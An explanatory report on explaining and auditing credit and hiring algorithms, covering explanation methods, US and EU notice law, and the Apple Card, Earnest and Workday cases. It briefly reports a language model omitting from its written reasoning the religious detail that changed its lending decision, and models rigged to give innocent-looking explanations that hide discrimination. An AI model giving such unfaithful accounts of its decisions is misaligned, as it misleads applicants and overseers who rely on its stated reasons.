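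Someone who wants to hide a model's discrimination can also manipulate the explanations these methods give. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models that decided purely on race or gender but still got mostly innocent-looking explanations. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the work and reports nearly identical results. Innocent-looking explanations from a vendor are therefore weak evidence that its model does not discriminate.

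### Whether the decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods cannot give a loan applicant proof that the lender made a mistake. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This looks absurd, so she may conclude that the model is broken. But even if her intuition is right, she has only shown that the model's estimate is wrong for some application similar to hers, and most models are wrong for some applications.

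Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If a lender rejects one applicant but would approve a nearly identical one, and the two should get the same decision, then one of the decisions is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether it is the rejection or the approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify better grounds for reversing a decision. One is incorrect data, such as the plumber's cleared debt, if the corrected record would pass. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for two years of plumbing work. The remaining one is disagreement among models that are equally well supported by the data. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, so they could have ended up with a different model that was just as accurate overall. The measure is:

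θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Suppose 30 out of 100 such models would approve the plumber and 70 would refuse her. Either 30 or 70 of them must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong in her case. This is a much better reason to look again at her refusal than one odd LIME weight, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. However, the lender would need someone to train the other models, and a vendor has little incentive to do so.

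*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and suggests letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. In the plumber's case, a counterfactual advising her to reduce her card balances to 50% of their limits would never mention the debt she had already cleared. But a feature attribution might list "unpaid debt" first, and she would spot the mistake at once. So an explanation can help someone find the evidence that overturns a decision, even though it isn't that evidence itself.

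### When a language model gives its own reasons

In the lending experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model's written reasoning seldom mentioned the religious detail that had reversed the decision. Their search, which also covered hiring and university admissions, discards factors that the written reasoning mentions. It can therefore find omissions but cannot measure how often the stated reasons are right.

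*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how informative a language model's explanations are by having other models predict its decisions with and without them. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best-performing models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

This result is compatible with the religion experiment, because reasoning that correctly cites income and debt will help someone predict most loan decisions but can still leave out religion in the few cases where it made the difference. A lender could reasonably use such explanations to get a general idea of how its model behaves, but could not rely on them to answer a discrimination complaint, which is about those few cases.

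Other researchers compare a language model's stated reasons with SHAP values computed for the same model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the stated reasons as unverified claims and any divergence from SHAP as a warning sign. That is sensible, but a divergence does not prove the stated reasons wrong, because SHAP's own ranking depends on the comparison chosen. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison with four small open models. They scored only 0.59 to 0.67 at separating loans that borrowers repaid from those they did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results may not tell lenders much, since they would have little reason to use models that poor, and stronger models might explain their decisions more or less accurately.

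Some lenders may prefer to keep their existing credit model and have a language model write the letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models were generally bad at working out for themselves which factors mattered most to a credit model. It recommends using them to put into words a ranking of those factors that someone else can check.

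The wording of each explanation still needs checking. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation with no basis in the attributions can be more persuasive than the correct one. Its audit compares the claims in each text with the attributions given to the language model. A lender could run the same check on every letter before sending it. The check would catch a letter that blamed income when the attributions identified debt, but it would not catch attributions based on an unsuitable comparison.

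### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her case: after-the-fact explanations may not be faithful to the model, and they present correlations rather than the original computation. Staff can follow the computation of an interpretable model such as a short table of points. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model.

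That criticism is true of LIME, which fits a simpler formula, but it is less fair to Shapley values, since the debt and history calculation used only the model's own outputs. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells lending models, makes this argument. But a model with 20 features has more than a million groups of features, so software often has to estimate the values from a sample.

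Sources disagree about how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model, such as logistic regression. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that gradient-boosted trees and their combinations perform best on credit benchmarks, and that institutions are unwilling to give up their advantage over readable models. Zest AI also describes interpretable models as less accurate, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Cofone and Strandburg think the loss is often small.

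These positions may be closer than they look. A benchmark can show that one kind of simple model performs worse than boosted trees on average, but not how well the best readable model would do on a particular lender's applicants. The lender can find out by training a readable model and boosted trees on its own past loans and comparing how many defaults and wrongly refused applicants each produces.

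The debt and history example shows where the loss comes from. If the four groups are the same size, the best table that only adds points starts at 0 and adds 15 for debt and 20 for history. It is wrong by 5 points for every group. A lender using this table with a threshold of 12% would refuse people with high debt alone, because the table puts their risk at 15% when their actual risk is 10%.

Adding a line to the table for applicants with both problems would make it exact, and any clerk could still read it. But a table with a line for each of the 190 pairs among 20 features would be too long to read in practice. This supports Zest AI's claim that some interpretable models are still hard to understand without a computer. Rudin's advice is therefore most convincing when only a few combinations of features matter much, which a lender can't know until somebody has checked.

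A readable model also doesn't show whether debt or history was the main reason, because the two still share 20 points. But the clerk can show all four risks to the applicant, who can compare them however she likes.

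## Giving the true reason for refusing credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles an applicant who is refused credit to specific reasons, so a lender cannot just show her some risk figures and let her work out what counted against her. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender either to state the principal reasons in the adverse action notice or to tell her that she can ask for them.

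A reason here means a statement of what caused the refusal. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is true of every applicant who scores below the 640 cutoff, and it is insufficient under Regulation B. "Insufficient income" is more specific, and a self-employed plumber would probably believe it, but it is false if her income raised her score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against her, so a true and lawful reason may not help her much. For example, the lender can give "length of residence"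 as the reason without adding that hers was too short.

### From a score to a letter

Before choosing reasons, the lender has to establish which part of its process led to the refusal. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score was borderline and an officer made the final decision, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. A lender that lists the applicant's lowest-scoring factors on every refusal letter will therefore give some applicants the wrong reasons, even if its scoring is perfect.

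The lender refused the plumber credit only because of her score. Suppose the vendor's model is a table that starts everyone at 300 and adds points for four factors. To explain the refusal, the lender needs the points she received for each factor, calculated from her data on the day of the decision. It cannot get them if the vendor sends only the total, or if nobody kept the data.

The lender must then decide which factors hurt the applicant most. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods but does not require a particular one. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In both, the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average become the reasons.

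| Factor | Plumber's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 50 | 72 | 22 | 95 | 45 |
| Payment record | 82 | 100 | 18 | 108 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 64 | 4 | 110 | 50 |
| Income | 120 | 106 | −14 | 115 | −5 |
| Score, including the first 300 | 612 | 642 | 30 | 728 | 116 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares the plumber with applicants who narrowly passed, its letter will list her card balances and payment record. If it compares her with all applicants, the letter will list the length of her credit history and her card balances. Both methods are accepted, but only the first letter would prompt her to check her payment record, where a debt she cleared in the spring still shows as open. Correcting it would raise her score to 661, enough for approval.

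With only four factors, the lender could list all three shortfalls. Real models often have dozens of factors, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must not leave out a principal reason, but the method it chooses largely determines which reasons count as principal.

To put the chosen factors into words, scoring software commonly returns reason codes, numbers that each stand for a phrase, and the lender's system prints the matching phrase. The printed reason can be wrong if no available phrase describes the factor that mattered. The instructions for Regulation B's sample forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warn that ticking the "closest identifiable factor" is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

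Another mistake is to give the factors behind a credit score as the reasons for refusing credit. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it along with the main factors that lowered it, normally up to four. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as the applicant's short time in business. The CFPB therefore does not accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

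### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB had addressed complex models directly in two circulars, which gave guidance on existing law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular confirmed that the notice requirement still applied to lenders that used AI in any part of a credit decision. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms and their ready-made reasons.

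CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

This did not remove the requirement to give accurate reasons, which comes from Regulation B and its commentary. In August 2026 they still contained the requirement and made no exception for models that are hard to explain. Lenders therefore still could not use a model's complexity as an excuse, although no current circular confirmed this. NCLC also explains how lawyers can continue to use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases.

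The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, though not the duty to give accurate reasons. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

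Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading. If they do agree, a refused applicant will find it harder to challenge a lender under ECOA using its results for different groups of applicants. The reasons in her refusal letter would then matter more, because they might be the only evidence she has of how the lender treated her.

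### Apple Card: reasons that did not reach the customer

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received a far better offer than his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

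The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. The department's analysts examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a statistical technique that can compare people with similar credit characteristics. Women and men with equivalent characteristics had similar results. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one was named on the mortgage. The department added that lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate the effects of past discrimination.

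It was more critical of how the bank dealt with customers. Cardholders had to wait six months before appealing their credit terms, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. The bank had been under pressure to meet a launch date, and seemed unprepared for a complex model's results to surprise people. Goldman Sachs and Apple later published more about how the bank set credit terms, and started a programme to help refused applicants qualify. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

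The law did not require an explanation for the entrepreneur's wife, because the bank had offered her a card. As the New York State Department of Financial Services points out, lenders must explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. Someone offered a $500 limit may therefore have less right to an explanation than someone who is refused credit.

When the regulator asked about the individual complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind every decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. The agent who spoke to the customer did not have this information, but that is a much easier problem to fix than an unexplainable model. However, the regulator's report does not describe how the bank identified the factors, so it is weak evidence that they were the main ones. The factors also included "credit score", which would leave most customers asking what was wrong with their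 score.

### Earnest: the reason missing from the menu

According to the Massachusetts attorney general, staff at the student loan company Earnest sometimes gave applicants the wrong reason for a refusal because the real one was missing from a drop-down menu. Earnest denied her allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement announced in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

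*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, describes how the company chose the reasons it gave for refusing credit. When employees refused an application by hand, they picked one to three reasons from a menu. Earnest's models used facts about applicants' education, such as their type of degree and the average loan default rate at their college. The menu did not always include all of these, so an employee who needed a missing reason would select another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work one out "without insight as to why" the lending model had refused the application.

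At least one of the lending models involved, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans, began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen. Staff could in principle have read the true reason for a refusal from it, but they could not select that reason for the notice. If the allegations are right, replacing a complex model with a readable one would not have been enough to make the notices accurate.

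The attorney general also alleged that staff made exceptions without proper control. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters (the staff who assess loan applications) could override the model on approvals and interest rates. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest also had no established practice for recording exceptions. If an underwriter refuses someone the model would have approved and leaves no record, nobody can later work out the true reason from the model.

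Earnest allegedly did not test its models, or the effect of certain inputs, for disparate impact, or its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. Until September 2017, its refinancing model used the college default rate, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions, so that model could have learned from the underwriters' inconsistent judgments. Earnest's policy required written certification that any new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any such certification.

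Earnest agreed to test its models every year and to stop using the college default rate and school rank. It also agreed to end any remaining automatic refusals of non-citizens without a green card. It must keep records of its decisions for four years, including those made by underwriters, and put controls on overrides. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction.

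The terms on notices are unusually demanding. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office required Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions. Earnest must also be able to check that each reason on every notice is accurate, which is much more demanding than approving a set of standard phrases. These terms bind only Earnest, but another lender could use them as a reasonable checklist.

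The case relied partly on ECOA, through the state's consumer protection law. After the 2026 changes, a defendant could object that ECOA does not cover a similar claim about disparate impact. That objection would not affect the allegations about inaccurate notices, because they do not depend on disparate impact.

### When the score is the decision

European courts have had to decide who owes the applicant an explanation when one company calculates the credit score and another refuses the loan. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

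This would have left her unable to get an explanation from anyone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand meaningful information about the logic of a decision made solely by automated means. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it would not have owed her that information. The lender might have owed it, but the Court of Justice observed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a lender in this position generally does not have it.

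The court therefore ruled that calculating a score can itself be the decision, if the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low. Calculating such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or done with the person's explicit consent, and there must also be safeguards, including a way for the person to contest the decision.

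The plumber's score of 612 would probably count as a decision under this ruling, because her lender refuses everyone below 640. A lender that often approved people below its threshold after reading their files could argue more convincingly that the score was only one piece of evidence. It would then have to tell her what its staff had considered.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Austrian case against Dun & Bradstreet was about what the explanation must contain. A customer with a good credit score had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of the company's automated assessment. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The Vienna court enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company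 had to do in practice.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the profile Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer might differ from the one it had used. If so, the company must explain the one it used. Even a clear explanation of a good score would not help someone who was refused because of a different, worse score.

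The explanation must also be short and clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. US law requires less. A US notice can list only "length of credit history", whereas the European customer must be able to understand how her data were used. However, a US lender must give or offer reasons whenever it refuses credit, while the European customer has to ask for them.

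Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company can still claim trade secrecy, but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer can see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The customer still might not see the weights behind her score, but the company can no longer refuse her all information simply because some of it is secret.

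Lenders may now receive more of these questions themselves. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog article on the ruling, describes new EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026. Under these rules, when a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation and a review, even if a person makes the final decision. But a lender that buys its scores may still lack the information that the SCHUFA judgment found lenders generally did not have. It will need to get that information from the agency, preferably before the first request arrives.

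### A notice nobody can check

Suppose the plumber's US lender receives a score and three reason codes from its vendor. The vendor recently added a factor to its model, the number of times an applicant has changed bank accounts, but no code for it, so the software returns the code for "length of credit history" instead. The lender sends the letter nine days after she applied. It gives three specific reasons, and a compliance officer checking its form would find nothing wrong.

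If the plumber complains, a clerk can open her file and confirm that her credit history is short, but this does not show that it caused the refusal. Most applicants have several weaknesses, so a false reason will often match something in the file and be hard to catch by reading letters.

The notice is unlawful if it leaves out the number of bank accounts when that was a principal reason for the refusal. If the vendor's codes are right, an identical notice is lawful, even though the lender's staff know no more about the decision. The lender can therefore comply with the law without knowing that it has. Relying on this would be risky, because the vendor's next update could make the codes wrong and the notices would look the same.

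The vendor's mistake would probably not excuse the lender. The CFPB protects a lender when a third party sends an inaccurate notice, provided that the lender supplied accurate information and had reasonable procedures. But here the vendor supplied the inaccurate information, and the lender sent it on.

If the lender had permission to run test cases, it could check the letter. It would change her credit history to that of a typical applicant who just passed and record how much the score rose, then do the same for the factors the letter left out. If changing the number of bank accounts raised the score by 30 points and changing the credit history raised it by 4, the letter would almost certainly be wrong. Checking a few dozen refusals after each update would probably expose a missing code, but it wouldn't catch every isolated error.

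Lenders have a good reply to much of this. Their methods for choosing reason codes are well established, and the CFPB's own commentary accepts two of them, along with any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender that follows the commentary can reasonably object when critics demand a deeper account of causes than the law requires. Industry lawyers have also played down some of the withdrawn guidance. In a discussion published by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, one described a different withdrawn document, on changes to existing credit, as not "all that pivotal".

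The reply is convincing for a points table. Every factor has its own points, so the shortfalls are exact, and a clerk with the table and the averages could check the plumber's letter in a few minutes. The two accepted methods can still rank her reasons differently, but each compares her with other applicants in a clearly defined way.

It is less convincing for a neural network or boosted trees. Both accepted methods need a separate score for each factor, and these models have no such scores when factors work in combination, as high debt and a short credit history did in the earlier example. A lender can use Shapley values to divide a combined effect among the factors, and for a points table they give exactly the same shortfalls as the accepted methods. But a complex model has no accepted result to compare them with, so it is unclear how a lender would show that its results were "substantially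 similar".

The reply also covers only the choice of factors, so it would not have helped with Earnest's alleged problem. Even a perfect method for choosing factors cannot put a reason on the letter if the menu doesn't include it.

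## Auditing hiring tools that employers did not build

US employers, unlike lenders, can generally turn someone down without giving a reason. An applicant who blames the software therefore needs an audit of its results across groups, to show, for example, whether it passes over people in their fifties more often than people in their thirties.

The auditor needs data on everyone who applied, including their age or any other characteristic being audited, and on what the system did with each applicant. The auditor also needs a standard for how large a difference between groups is too large, and should be independent, since a vendor has an interest in the result of an audit of its own product. An employer that builds its own tool holds the data and controls access to the system. When an employer rents a tool, the evidence is split between it and the vendor, and both may have reasons to keep their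 part private.

### What the employer and the vendor each hold

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example needs a warehouse supervisor, and 400 people apply through Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. The retailer has switched on a feature called Candidate Skills Match. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the software extracts skills from the job posting and from each application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low, unless the result is pending or the software cannot score the application.

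A retailer's hiring software grades 50 applicants "strong". A busy recruiter reads those 50 applications, interviews eight people and sends everyone else a standard rejection. One of the people rejected is a 52-year-old stock controller whom the software graded "low". The software doesn't reject her, but its grade determines the outcome because nobody opens her application. Neither she nor the recruiter knows what lowered her grade. If the retailer had instead told the software to reject everyone without a forklift licence, the retailer could explain the rejection in a sentence, because it wrote the rule.

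An auditor looking into her grade would find the records divided roughly like this:

| Record | The employer | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the feature was on | Chose the setting | Can see the setting |
| Applications and grades | Owns them | Stores them, but its contracts restrict access |
| Who got interviews and jobs | Made those decisions | Stores what the employer entered |
| Applicants' ages | May have birth dates or graduation years | May store the same data, with the same restrictions |
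| How the feature was built | Usually knows little | Knows |
| Workday's own bias tests | Does not have them | Has them, but keeps them confidential |

### The claim against Workday

This division of records has become a central problem in *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the first US lawsuits over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected each time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

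A long run of rejections proves little by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had those odds, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But for jobs with 200 applicants per offer, an average candidate would have a 61% chance of 100 straight rejections. Separating the software's effect from ordinary competition requires comparing many applicants.

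The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley proceed on disparate impact, which does not require intent. Workday could be liable even though it hired nobody for its customers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the rejection of some candidates and the advancement of others.

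The agent theory does not cover a vendor whose software only applies criteria that the employer picked. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, nobody would hold the spreadsheet's maker responsible. Workday's liability therefore depends on whether its software takes part in the decision, as it arguably did when it graded the stock controller.

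On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants to be told of the case and join it. At this stage Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants' claims were similar, so the order is not a finding that the tools discriminate. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. The judge answered that a "low" grade could count as denying a recommendation, and told the parties to work out whether a "fair" or a "good" would count too.

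Applicants cannot easily tell whether they belong to this group, because they don't see which features an employer has switched on. That August, HR Dive reported that Workday had to give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled its AI features, so the administrator could check who was eligible.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Trump directed the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, but they have to obtain the evidence without the agency's help.

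### The ruling on evidence

The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant data and for its own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in a ruling of 29 May 2026.

A party to a US lawsuit has to hand over only what is in its possession, custody or control. Workday stores the applicant data on its computers, but under its standard contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in that content (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). The contract lets Workday disclose data when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would be enough. However, customers can go to court to stop such a disclosure, as Favro points out in *AI Governance*. Judge Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to get the data on demand and therefore did not control it.

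This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the May 2025 order, in which Judge Lin pointed to the same exception for court orders and thought Workday could probably get the data needed to notify applicants. The rulings concern different tasks, so they don't strictly conflict, but they show how much can depend on one clause that no applicant has seen.

The plaintiffs can instead subpoena the employers, and have tried. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the companies told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. Some of the delay is the plaintiffs' own fault. In January the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that their lawyers had not subpoenaed anyone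 in the three months since receiving a customer list, and that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

The plaintiffs could not obtain the bias tests because of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers about legal advice, but not normally the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test data and computer code are such facts, produced by data scientists. Workday replied that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests existed to inform legal advice, and that only people who needed them for that purpose could see them.

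Judge Beeler agreed with Workday. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, explains that she distinguished raw applicant data, which is not privileged, from a lawyer's choice of which applicants to test and how to compare them, which can reveal the lawyer's thinking. On that reasoning, the privilege covered the test data, the code and the results. PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's article, states that Workday had to produce the historical data used in its bias audits, but four accounts by lawyers, all more detailed, describe the testing data as protected.

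The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing an outside auditor its test data for Spotlight, another feature that matches candidates to jobs. The judge rejected this because Workday had mentioned the tests outside the case but had not relied on their results in court. If Workday ever does rely on them to show that its tools are fair, Houston Harbaugh warns, it risks having to disclose the data. For now, the plaintiffs cannot use the tests as evidence that the tools are unfair.

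The plaintiffs got some of Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. These reports are a poor substitute for applicant data. The standard one, EEO-1, counts employees by sex, race and type of job, but leaves out age and rejected applicants.

### The case since June 2026

On 22 June Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that under this law an agent such as Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so its liability does not depend on its customers' liability. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and the judge held that this was enough of a link to the state even for applicants who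 live elsewhere. She removed a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own recruits with the tools, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it.

Two days later she left the ruling on evidence in place. In July she also refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's page of headlines on the case.

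No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages.

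Those are real gaps in the plaintiffs' case, though one would expect them after a ruling that denied the plaintiffs the applicant data. Workday has a better point about the plaintiffs' own accounts, which describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a disputed feature as from 112 that had. Rejection rates could still differ between the two groups, but the plaintiffs would need the data to show it. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

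### New York City's law and the impact ratio

In New York City, an employer may need an audit even if nobody sues. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day. The required test does not cover age or disability, so an audit that fully complied with this law would not test Mobley's age claim.

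The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If employer A selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of a possible problem. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so employer A could publish its 0.60 and go on using the tool without breaking that law. The published figure might still prompt a lawsuit under other laws.

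The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. Five men out of ten and three women out of ten give 0.60 as well, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Under the city's rules, an auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This makes sense for a vendor, which can arrange one audit for many customers, and for small employers with too few applicants to test. But suppose employer B uses the same tool with the opposite result, and each employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

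| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 800 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Women at employer A and men at employer B each have reason to complain, but the combined audit shows perfect equality. Employer A could post that result on its website in good faith.

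This can happen even when the results aren't opposite. If A had only 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the other employers in the audit had 9,900 of each and selected 40% of both, the combined ratio would be 0.995. Workday has argued that the effect of one of its products would vary with each employer's existing workforce. Judge Lin replied that plaintiffs could still use statistics to prove a net effect. That is reasonable for a claim against the vendor, but a net effect near zero wouldn't help a woman rejected by employer A.

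For tools that give scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss differences between groups among the highest scorers. Say 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 60 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.67.

### How the law has worked

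*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required postings and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A retailer whose recruiters consider a tool's grade alongside work experience could honestly conclude that it needs no audit, and from outside it would look the same as a retailer ignoring the law.

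Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fairly unbiased, or because employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

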